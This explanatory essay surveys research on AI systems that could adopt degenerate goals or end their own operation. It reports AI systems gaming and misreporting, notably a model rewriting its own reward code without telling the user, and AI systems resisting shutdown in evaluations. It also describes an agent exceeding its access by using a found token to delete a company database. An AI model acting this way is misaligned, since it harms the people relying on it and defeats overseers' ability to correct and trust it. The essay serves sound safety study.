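# Could powerful AI systems adopt degenerate or self-terminating goals, and could such failures be detected early?

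## What degenerate and self-terminating goals are

A capable artificial intelligence (AI) system might fail by ceasing to pursue anything its designers wanted. Its goal is degenerate if it instead pursues something empty, such as the highest possible score on its own measure of success, and self-terminating if it leads the system to end its own operation. Much of the subject is prediction about systems more capable than today's, but published experiments have shown some similar behavior on a small scale.

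An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A company might use one to resolve customer complaints, with a counter that adds one point for each complaint resolved. The agent could then find the file that holds the counter, set the number to its maximum and stop answering complaints.

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) reports a partial version of this. Researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, then gave it access to a version of its own training code. The model rewrote the code that scored it in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model that had not been trained on the cheating tasks never did so in 100,000 trials. In one published example, the model made the code return a perfect 100 every time and did not tell the user. The set-up was artificial because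 the researchers told the model that it was in training. The experiment also did not test whether a model would stop working after tampering with its score.

An agent can also end its own run because every alternative scores worse. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a small example. The agent can move back and forth between two positions until time runs out, or step into a third position, which ends the run. The agent loses one point per step. With a limit of ten steps, for example, staying to the end scores −10 and leaving at once scores −1, so leaving at once is correct. If the agent gains a point per step instead, the same choices score +10 and +1, and leaving at once is the worst choice.

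### Reward, goals and instructions

Developers build a language-model agent in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant or agent. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, divides post-training into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate worked examples. Preference tuning trains it using a learned judge of what people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to check the answers, for instance by running a test on code that the model wrote. The reward is the number such scoring produces.

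*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes one common method of using scores to update a model. The model attempts the same task several times, and the training process compares each score with the group's average. If four attempts at fixing a bug score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. The update makes the steps of the successful attempt more probable and the steps of the failures less probable. If all four attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

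This arithmetic does not require the model to know that a reward exists. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes this point by saying that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The groove is whatever habit or aim produced the rewarded behaviour. It might be an aim to raise the reward, but that would need separate evidence.

A model has a goal, roughly, if it steers towards the same outcome across varied circumstances. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses the standard example of a mouse in a maze. The mouse has the goal of reaching the cheese to the extent that this hypothesis predicts its moves well. The hypothesis gains support if the mouse changes course when someone moves the cheese, and loses support if the mouse wanders at random.

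*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) sets a stricter test, based on what happens inside the system. Under this test, a model plans towards a goal if it represents outcomes it could influence, represents predictions about which actions lead to which outcomes, and consistently uses both to choose actions that it predicts will bring about some favoured set of outcomes. A trained reflex can pass the mouse test in familiar surroundings but fail this one.

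Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse in a maze with no cheese does as well by wandering at random as by searching, so its behaviour cannot show whether it was looking for cheese. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, are less pessimistic, but they too find no established method for attributing goals to agents. They also point out that a failed task may reflect a lack of ability rather than the agent's aims. These doubts matter more here than for an agent working on a visible project, because an agent that has stopped gives an observer very little behaviour to predict.

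A system can learn a goal that differs from the reward used to train it, and Ngo and colleagues give a simple example. In a toy environment, agents earned reward for opening boxes, each of which took one key. Boxes outnumbered keys throughout training, so collecting every key was always useful. When the researchers then made keys outnumber boxes, the agents still competently collected keys, even though most could no longer open anything. This behaviour fitted a goal of having keys rather than opening boxes.

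Instructions differ from both the reward used in training and the goal a model learns from it. A developer might reward a coding agent in training for every test its code passes, and a user might later tell the agent to fix a bug without changing the tests. The agent reads that instruction at the start of the job, but whether it obeys depends on what it learned in training. If it learned the goal "make the tests pass", it has a reason to edit the tests whatever the user wrote.

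### Final and instrumental goals

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve something else. Arghal and colleagues tested this difference by having an openly available language model cross a grid world, a maze of squares written out as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key it needed and reached the exit every time. With the door removed, an agent that treated the key as purely instrumental should have ignored it, but this one still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves went towards it. The researchers treat the key as a distraction, but the result shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether something is only a means or has begun to attract the agent in its own right.

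Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that a system could combine almost any degree of intelligence with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which a system could apply to counting the grains of sand on an island as readily as to curing a disease. He claims only that such combinations are logically possible and does not estimate how often training would produce them. But his argument implies that we cannot rely on a sufficiently clever system to see that its goal is pointless and drop it.

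Survival is an instrumental goal on this account. Bostrom notes that designers could build an agent that places no final value on its own existence. Such an agent would still usually have a reason to survive, because it is more likely to achieve a future goal if it is still running. That reason disappears when stopping would serve the goal better.

As a working definition, a degenerate goal is one that a system can meet in full without doing anything its designers wanted. The term is not an established one. The plainest example is holding a reward counter at its maximum. Seizing the reward signal or its measurement is known in the literature as wireheading. Shutdown is a degenerate goal for an agent built to run a warehouse, but not for one built to seek shutdown. Bostrom's example of computing the digits of pi indefinitely falls outside the definition because the task has no end. It is just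 as useless to a designer with other plans, but a system with that goal would keep working and keep needing computers.

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the intended task. The term describes behaviour, and the behaviour can occur without a degenerate goal behind it. DeepMind (2020), which collected around 60 examples, compares it to a student who copies homework to get the right answers. We cannot tell from the copying alone what the student wants, which might be good marks by any means or more free time.

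### Three kinds of self-termination

A system self-terminates when it takes an action that ends its own operation. Suppose a log shows that an agent issued the command to shut itself down six hours into a long job. The shutdown could have any of three explanations.

If an agent has its own termination as a final goal, we should expect it to seek shutdown from many different starting points, and to look for another way to stop if engineers disable the shutdown command.

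An agent may also end its own episode as the best means to another goal. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes agents that learned to lose a life at a precise moment in the video game Road Runner, which sent them back to repeat part of the first level. Points came more easily there than on the second level, so dying raised the score. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) examines a method in which a second network rates how closely the agent's actions resemble an expert's, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one variant, the agent's reward is the logarithm of that rating. The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, so every step lowers the agent's total reward, and the agent tends to end the episode by the fastest route available, even when that route skips the task.

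Language-model agents can show a milder form of this failure, in which they stay switched on but do nothing. Li and Shi trained agents with penalties for forbidden actions. When they removed the reward for finishing the task and left only the penalties, success fell to zero in every training run, because an agent that takes no action incurs no penalty. They call this the inaction trap. The penalties did not have this effect when combined with a reward for outcomes. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, a small model trained on both penalties and outcomes took about 13 productive actions per task, compared with about 4 for one trained on outcomes alone, although neither solved many of the tasks.

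In these cases, stopping was the best means to a high score, and training reinforced it. That does not show that the agent represented the score, predicted how stopping would affect it and chose to stop for that reason, as the test from Ngo and colleagues would require. A simple network may have learned only to make a certain move when a certain screen appears.

The remaining possibility is a breakdown, in which the agent stops but not because of any stable goal. It loses track of its task, repeats itself, writes that the work is finished or hopeless, and exits. Researchers have recorded roughly similar episodes in current systems.

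An agent that quits a task has not failed if its designers asked for that behavior. For example, *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested 12 language models with prompts that allowed them to quit, and one version included an explicit instruction to quit when they met ambiguity or risk.

The reason an agent stopped determines where an investigator should look. If the rewards made stopping worthwhile, the evidence is in the reward design, and a developer can sometimes find it by hand, as in the *DERAIL* task. An agent that reasons about consequences should also change its behaviour once the rewards no longer favour stopping, while one that has only learned the habit will need retraining. A final goal of shutdown would persist after the rewards changed, and the evidence for it would have to come from many varied trials or from the model's internals. A breakdown involves no plan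 to stop, so the signs would be disorder in the hours beforehand, such as repeated actions or contradictory accounts of the task, and probably a different ending when developers ran the same job again. Software that monitors for confusion could easily miss an agent that behaves coherently and quits because quitting is the better option.

### Why a stop can do harm

A system that merely stops is probably safer than one that seizes resources, but people may depend on it, and it may do damage before it stops.

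A case from April 2026 illustrates both points, although it was not a self-termination. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and customer records. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* (2026) relays the account of its founder, Jer Crane. He says a coding agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task, found an access token elsewhere in the system and used it to delete the company's main database and the backups in nine seconds. Rental firms lost access to recent reservations, and the company later restored only part of the data. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that some observers would not rule out user error. An agent trying to end its own run could have the same permissions, and the quickest way to stop might be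 to delete whatever it runs on.

Developers are likely to restart a system that switches itself off, but a fresh copy with the same training and the same payoffs has the same reason to stop, possibly at a worse moment. Penalising the shutdown without finding its cause may not help. Ngo and colleagues warn that when supervisors penalise the misbehaviour they catch, a system may learn which misbehaviour goes unnoticed. For example, it could idle while reporting steady progress, which is harder to spot than switching itself off.

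Researchers disagree about how likely powerful AI systems are to adopt degenerate or self-terminating goals. Some expect capable agents to protect their goals and their own existence, which would make self-termination rare. Others argue that goals can change or lose their meaning, that capable systems will take the easiest reward, or that an agent's best option can be to end itself. Still others worry that training can produce goals nobody chose, especially in mesa-optimisers, trained models that search for ways to meet an objective of their own. Sceptics reply that present failures are malfunctions that don't come from any goal. Much of the disagreement is about whether present agents keep their goals over long tasks, why developers may miss a failure, and what they can detect in time through monitoring and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings).

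## The view that capable agents protect their goals and their existence

If this view is right, degenerate goals and self-termination should become rarer as AI systems grow more capable. A capable agent can predict that making its goal trivial or switching itself off would leave its current goal unachieved, so it has a reason to avoid both.

Omohundro argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost all self-improving systems will protect their goals from modification and themselves from harm. He calls these tendencies drives, meaning only that they will be present unless designers counteract them. Bostrom accepts the idea but dislikes the word. He thinks an AI system could protect its goals without feeling any drive to do so, just as people file tax returns to avoid trouble.

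### How the argument works

An agent that always takes the action it expects to serve its goal best would judge a change of goal by the goal it has now. After the change, it would work toward something else, which would nearly always serve its current goal worse, so it keeps the goal it has.

Suppose an agent assigns one unit of value to each catalogued book. If it keeps this goal, it will catalogue 80 more books. It could instead rewrite its goal so that it values only a number stored in its own memory. It would then finish the 5 books already on its desk, set the number to 1,000 and stop. The agent makes this choice before the rewrite, when it still values only catalogued books. It therefore compares 80 books with 5, ignores the 1,000 units that its changed self would count, and keeps its goal.

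The argument about shutdown has the same form. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk on his paper, gives the example of a chess robot, which can play no more chess once someone turns it off. If the cataloguing agent expects an engineer to switch it off after 10 books, avoiding the shutdown is worth 70 books to it, minus any books it gives up to avoid being switched off.

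But survival is only an instrumental goal, so if the engineer plans to install a replacement that will catalogue 90 books, the agent serves its goal better by allowing the shutdown. Bostrom therefore treats protecting the goal as more fundamental than survival, at least for software that can copy itself or switch bodies. An agent's decision to end its own run is consistent with this view if something else will continue to pursue its goal.

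Both writers allow exceptions. An agent might delete a part of its goal it never expects to use, if storing that part takes a lot of resources. It might adopt a desire for revenge and show it to its rivals, because a credible threat of retaliation can deter them. Bostrom adds that an agent might take on the final goal of honouring its commitments, so that others will trust it enough to make deals. In these cases the agent changes its goal because the change serves the goal it already has. None of these exceptions gives the cataloguing agent a reason to prefer a number in its memory.

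### The formal version

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put the argument into mathematical form and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, each action has two parts: a move in the world, and a choice of the utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. A utility function is a rule that gives every history of actions and observations a number, here between 0 and 1. The agent scores an action like this:

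value of an action = expected utility of the resulting history + γ × expected value of everything after it

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later utility count for less. The agents differ in which utility function they put into this sum, and in how they expect their future selves to act. Applied loosely to the cataloguing example, the rules give these results:

| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects its future self to follow | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching |
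|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | either its present or its changed policy (the result is the same) | 80 | 1,000 |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | 80 | 80 |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy its changed self would have | 80 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it submit a command to reset its utility function. It sets the function to always return 1. However badly it then plays, its total is 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible (10 if γ is 0.9). Such an agent might afterwards aim only to survive and keep receiving its false score, or it might be indifferent to being shut down. The paper leaves open which.

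The ignorant agent assumes that its future self will keep following its present plan, however it changes its own code. It therefore has no reason to make or avoid such changes, so it could wreck itself by accident.

Only the realistic agent reliably refuses harmful self-modifications. The proof starts by assuming that the agent's current policy is the best one by its original utility function. Handing control to a policy that would act worse after some possible observation would lower expected value, so the agent never does it. The next policy is therefore as good as the last, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

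Everitt and colleagues concede that it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents perform well according to their original utility function. The result holds for whatever goal the agent starts with. The agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a wrongly specified goal, and it would protect a degenerate goal just as firmly.

### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that an agent already has a definite goal, and that the goal keeps its meaning as the agent learns. In an ontological crisis, the terms of the goal stop referring to anything in the agent's model of the world, so the agent would have no clear standard for rejecting a change. Omohundro acknowledges that the first builders may leave a system's goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. He expects the system to work out those goals and write them down clearly, because its future versions will need to know them.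 Until it does, it may not recognise which changes threaten its goals.

The goal must also be about the world, not the reward signal. If the only goal of Omohundro's chess robot were to maximise an internal count of its wins, it could wirehead, and protecting its goal would mean protecting its freedom to do so. For the same reason, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, which builds on Omohundro's argument, sets aside agents whose only goal is to maximise expected reward. Even the theorem about realistic agents does not rule out wireheading, because a chess agent could leave its utility function untouched and alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

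Finally, the agent has to choose consistently. Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so keeps travelling in a circle, spending time and energy without ending up better off. He argues that competitors exploit such inconsistencies and that a self-improving system will remove them in advance. But he also says that competition corrects only the weaknesses that someone is currently exploiting. An agent with inconsistent preferences could reject a change to its goal in the morning and accept the same change in the afternoon.

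### Whether an agent would trust its successor

Omohundro expects capable systems to improve themselves and thinks trying to stop them is hopeless. For example, a system that could not edit its own code might build a separate agent to run the improved version. But an improved system is also a risk to the goal it is meant to serve. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) starts from much the same premises and concludes that most systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to.

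Salib gives the example of an AI system that makes paper clips and builds a stronger system to collect steel for it. The new system starts dismantling the hardware its maker runs on. Giving the new system a copy of its maker's goal may not help. If the goal credits each system only with the paper clips it makes itself, the two will compete for the same steel, and the new system is stronger. The maker could instead give both systems a shared score or modify its own code, but Salib argues that it would still face much the same difficulties that people face in aligning AI.

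Whether a system holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains certain abilities. If it can improve itself before it can recognise the danger, it may go ahead. If it already knows how to give a successor its own goals, it can go ahead safely. Salib thinks that systems of roughly human ability will probably recognise the danger but be unable to remove it, and he predicts that AI progress will pause at that level for a time, at least if the systems get to decide. He also thinks they could cooperate to avoid an arms race more easily than people can.

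A risk alone does not support this conclusion, because the agent also has to consider what it would gain. Suppose the cataloguing agent expects 80 books to be catalogued if it stays as it is, 400 if it builds a successor that shares its goal, and 5 if it builds one that does not. Building the successor is worthwhile if the chance that it will share the goal is above about 19 per cent. If a successor that shares the goal would catalogue only 100 books, the chance has to be above about 79 per cent. An agent that cares strongly about its goal might therefore accept a serious risk of losing it, so goal protection does not guarantee that the goal survives.

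### From theory to prediction

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions how much these arguments predict about real systems. He criticizes the claim that it would be hard to build competent agents that shut down on request when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Much of his criticism also applies to the weaker claim that capable agents will usually protect themselves.

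He points out that an agent may have many goals, so survival may help with one of them without being best overall. The cataloguing agent might lose 70 books by shutting down, but if it also valued the librarian's wishes and counted disobeying them as a loss of 100, it would stop when asked. We would need to know an agent's goals and how it weighs them to predict whether it would resist shutdown.

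Thorstad makes a related point about a 2024 theorem by Elliott Thornley, which concerns an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Suppose the agent values continued operation at 80 and shutdown at 10. If there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button, leaving it alone has an expected value of 45. Cutting the chance to 10 per cent raises the expected value to 73, so the agent interferes. But the theorem does not establish which outcome an agent will prefer. Under its conditions, an agent that preferred the results of being shut down would just as reliably try to get the button pressed.

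A shutdown request can change that preference by giving the agent new information. If the librarian urgently asks the agent to stop, the agent may infer that carrying on would cause a flood, and revise the value of continuing from 80 to −100. The agent then helps to shut itself down, because raising the chance of a press to 90 per cent is now worth −1, while cutting it to 10 per cent is worth −89.

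Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar give another formal argument. Many reward functions fit the same training. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, most would favour continuing in an unfamiliar situation with one way to shut down and many ways to continue. Thorstad replies that trained models generalise from what they have learned, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one merely because no albino snakes appeared in training.

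These objections are strongest against agents that have learned to care at least somewhat about what people want. An agent whose only goal is to hold a counter at its maximum has no reason to stop when warned of a flood, unless the water would reach its computer. Thorstad recognises that defenders of the theory could assume this kind of indifference, but asks them to argue for it. His paper therefore gives reason to doubt that such agents are likely, but little reassurance about how one would behave if training produced it.

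### Survival behaviour in present models

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents in a simulated world modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents competing for resources. The agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid, spent energy at every step and died when they ran out. They received instructions describing the world and the available actions, but no instruction to survive.

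In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each, and the environment contained no more. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in half. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. When the instructions presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so each probably comes from about six trials.

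The researchers also told agents to fetch a treasure. With a safe route, GPT-4o complied every time, but when the route crossed lethal poison its compliance fell to 33 per cent. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both conditions. GPT-4o's refusals fit Omohundro's argument only if it expected to die before reaching the treasure, since an agent that valued survival only as a means to the treasure would otherwise have had no reason to turn back. That expectation may have been correct, since GPT-4.1 got only about half as far through the poison as it did on the safe route. Masumori and Ikegami suggest another explanation, that models pick up survival habits from their pretraining text. Such habits would not depend on any calculation about goals.

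Thorstad discusses a more direct test, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 nevertheless answered further problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else cut its rate to 2 per cent. When researchers at DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions explain much of the result. A strong final goal of survival should have been harder to remove by rewording the request.

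Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tried to address this ambiguity in *ShutdownMod*, the newest evaluation. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and asked seven models to respond. They tested each model on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three software datasets, with six versions of the request and ten points of interruption, for 63,000 tests in total. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from their authorised operator. Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on bug-fixing tasks, 3.6 per cent on command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent on recorded sessions with real developers.

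The researchers also ran the first two sets of tasks without the signature check, and in a smaller experiment they hid false shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read. These are the results for the command-line tasks:

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without signature check | Stopped for a hidden false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
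| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of the apparent resistance here may be caution about forged orders. In the main tests on command-line tasks, 39 per cent of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, and most of these came from Qwen. In some cases, the models that were hardest to trick into stopping also ignored genuine requests that they could not check.

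Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and still did not stop, so doubt about the sender does not explain every refusal. In the sessions with real developers, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after a successful check. Across the three datasets, between 12 and 26 per cent of non-compliant responses put the task first. Kimi K3, for instance, verified one request but asked to postpone the shutdown because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. This resembles the instrumental reason for survival that Omohundro and Bostrom describe, although Biyani and colleagues warn that an agent's stated reason does not establish its motive.

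The low rates are weak evidence against the theory, because the goals given to agents in the tests were ordinary software tasks. A model might resist more strongly to protect a goal it had acquired in training. The tests also began only after a request had arrived, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would have counted as fully compliant.

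## The view that an agent's goals can change or lose their meaning

A capable agent may try to protect its goal, as Omohundro and Bostrom expect, but it can do so only while the goal still makes sense to it. It might learn that the things the goal refers to do not exist. Ordinary learning might also change what the agent values or how it interprets a fixed goal. Other agents might give it a good reason to rewrite the goal, or it might reconsider the goal and drop it.

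This view involves three separate claims: that an agent's goal can change, that it can change into an empty one, and that the agent may then end its own operation. Most of the arguments support only the first.

### When the world model changes

An agent predicts the results of its actions with a model of the world, sometimes called its ontology. If its goal is a preference among the states of that model, replacing the model can leave the goal undefined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It first uses classical physics to calculate the temperature from the movement of atoms. It then switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Nobody has altered the goal, but the agent can no longer tell which states of the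 world satisfy it, and must settle this before it can plan.

Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. AIXI, a theoretical agent that tries to maximise the values arriving on its reward channel, works this way. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and such an agent would have a reason to wirehead.

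He proposes translating the goal instead. The agent builds a map, φ, from each state of the new model to the states of the old model that it may correspond to, with a probability for each. The value of a new state is then an average:

value of new state s = sum over old states t of (probability of t given s) × (old value of t)

To find φ, the agent looks for a pair of maps between the two models that let each reproduce the other's predictions. It takes a state in the new model, translates it into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back with the second map. This translated prediction should match the new model's direct prediction, and the same should hold in the other direction. After translation, the models should also predict the same observations. A search program adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence,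 a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. He ran the search ten times from random starting points and kept the best map. For comparison, the last column below shows his map applied to a different goal, standing on the third of the old squares.

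| New square | Corresponding old square | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the old third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end is preserved, partly because the agent can see when it is there. It is less clear whether the other goal, standing on the third square, is preserved. The old third square was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, but no square in the longer corridor is both. The map favours the fourth square, but a designer who had meant "two steps from the left" would have wanted the third.

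De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and large models require too much computation. Even in the corridor, the search found several solutions that no small adjustment could improve, so a less careful search could have ended with a worse translation.

*Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014) describes a harder case, in which an AI system's goal is to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven. The system starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but later reaches a complete scientific understanding of people and concludes that there are no souls. Tegmark asks what it would do next and leaves the question open.

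De Blanc's method could give either of two bad results. In the old model, going to church helped to save a soul, but in the new model it leads only to having been to church. A map that matches the models by their structure could pair those two outcomes, and the system would keep getting people to go to church even after learning that this saves nobody. Alternatively, the search might find no useful match and treat every new state as equally likely to correspond to each old one. If there were four old states, one with a value of 1 and the others with a value of 0, every new state would be worth 0.25, and the system would have no reason to prefer any outcome to any other.

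Tegmark thinks the same could happen to any goal stated in terms of our present understanding, such as making human life as meaningful as possible. As an agent becomes more intelligent, it might discover that its old goals are "misguided, meaningless or even undefined". He expects goals to stay well defined only if they are stated in physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles, and he sees no reason to think that pursuing any of these would be good for people.

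This sets a very high standard for a meaningful goal. Engineers who learn quantum physics still build thermostats, because temperature remains a useful quantity even if atoms are not what people once thought. A capable agent could probably keep pursuing many ordinary goals after a similar change in its understanding, especially if it knew why its designers had chosen them. De Blanc also suggests that designers could list the models the agent might adopt and translate the goal into all of them before switching the agent on. That would help if the corridor turned out to be longer than expected, but hardly if the agent discovered something nobody had thought of.

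### How learning can shift a goal

A goal can also change gradually, and *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two ways this happens. In motivation drift, the agent comes to value different things, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. In representation drift, the agent keeps its goal but interprets the world differently, and so applies the goal differently. The paper's example is someone who protects pets, decides that cows count as pets, and then protects cows as well.

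They trace motivation drift in people to the way the brain learns from reward. Something that reliably predicts a reward becomes rewarding in itself. People learn to want money because it buys other things, and some then pursue it for its own sake, turning an instrumental goal into a final one. This saves them from working out each time why money is useful, but it makes their eventual goals hard to predict.

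Herd and colleagues argue that representation drift becomes more dangerous under the obvious remedy, which is to fix the goal in the agent's code and make the agent evaluate every action by its predicted effect on that goal. An agent with the fixed goal of making people happy might at first do so in conventional ways that please its designers. As it learns more, it may conclude that forcibly giving people heroin would meet the goal better. A general instruction to check with a human before doing anything the human might not like offers limited protection, because the agent has to interpret that instruction too.

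Motivation drift can protect against this kind of error. Herd and colleagues discuss a Christian who helps the poor in order to follow God's word, then loses their faith and goes on helping. They suggest that helping had gained its own value through long association with the religious goal, so it survived when the original reason disappeared. They also describe Richard Loosemore's proposal to spread motivation over very many concepts, so that a change in the meaning of one would not greatly change what the whole system pursues.

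Designers face a trade-off. An agent that can acquire new values may drift from its assigned goal, while an agent with one fixed goal relies entirely on its interpretation of that goal's wording. Most of the evidence that Herd and colleagues offer is about people and other animals, so it shows that learning systems can drift but not how fast an artificial one would.

Representation drift could produce a degenerate goal. Take the agent from the previous section that values catalogued books. If it gradually came to count any text file as a book, it could generate a million blank files and catalogue those. It would meet the goal as it understood it, but do nothing useful for the library. It would never have decided to change the goal, so a disposition to resist such changes would not have prevented this.

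### When rewriting a goal pays

Some agents might change their goals on purpose. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) accept that an agent should judge any change by the goal it has now. They argue that a change can pass this test if the agent cares how others will treat it and those others can at least partly see its goal.

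One example involves a promise. Suppose an agent that values only paperclips would gain 10 of them if Alice helped it, and it promises her a reward that would leave it with 3 fewer. Once she has helped, the agent does better by breaking the promise. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the agent gets nothing. If the agent visibly rewrote its utility function so that breaking a promise counted as a loss of 5 paperclips, it would give her the reward. Alice would know this and help, and the agent would end up with 7 paperclips instead of none.

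How much of its goal the agent would give up depends on its surroundings. If it is by far the most powerful agent around, it doesn't need to win anyone's trust and keeps its goal. If it faces a few powerful rivals or partners, it probably makes some changes. It would give up the most in a crowd of equally advanced systems competing for scarce resources, where a slight disadvantage is fatal and nobody can arrange a truce. If each prefers the ally whose utility function gives the most weight to loyalty, an agent that gives it 51 per cent will beat one that gives it 50. The contest then repeats at 52 and 53, until the survivors have sacrificed almost everything they originally valued. An agreed limit would stop this, but each agent would worry that the others were cheating.

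An agent can also end up working against its original goal through a series of changes that were each reasonable by the goal it had at the time. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. They then meet a stronger system that values thumbtacks, wants to avoid paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose the former paperclip maximiser expects war to leave 40 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks, and surrender to leave no paperclips and 200 thumbtacks. Its new utility function gives each item half a point, so war scores 40 and surrender scores 100, and it surrenders. Under its original goal, war would have scored 40 and surrender zero.

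The agent could have protected itself by agreeing to the alliance only on the condition that any later change would also serve its original goal. Miller and colleagues expect many agents to do this, so they think a paperclip maximiser's concern for paperclips would probably never fall to zero. But the condition makes the agent a less attractive ally, because the thumbtack maximiser cannot be sure that its partner will keep valuing thumbtacks.

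This argument limits the claim that agents will preserve their goals but does not refute it. Both assume that an agent judges changes by its present goal, and the argument shows that changing the goal is sometimes the better choice by that standard. Miller and colleagues use it against a strong reading of Bostrom's claim about intelligence and goals, which holds that nearly any goal could accompany nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. They do not dispute the weaker claim that each combination is possible in some environment.

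The argument also doesn't imply that agents will end up with empty goals. An agent under this sort of pressure adopts goals that make it a better ally or a more frightening enemy, and both require it to do things. A system that wanted only to hold a counter at its maximum would have little to offer a partner. But an agent that adopts goals under this pressure might still stop pursuing everything its designers built it for.

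### Whether reflection could overturn a goal

An agent might also examine its goal and decide it is not worth having. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that a generally intelligent system should be able to do this. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal, from general intelligence, which includes everything people can think about. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was a good way to spend a life, and stop. A system that far exceeded people in nearly every kind of thinking should be able to ask the same question.

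Müller and Cannon say that anyone who denies this view must claim that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, would not do so, would never revise them, or would not act on the revisions. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so they think each of these claims needs substantial new arguments.

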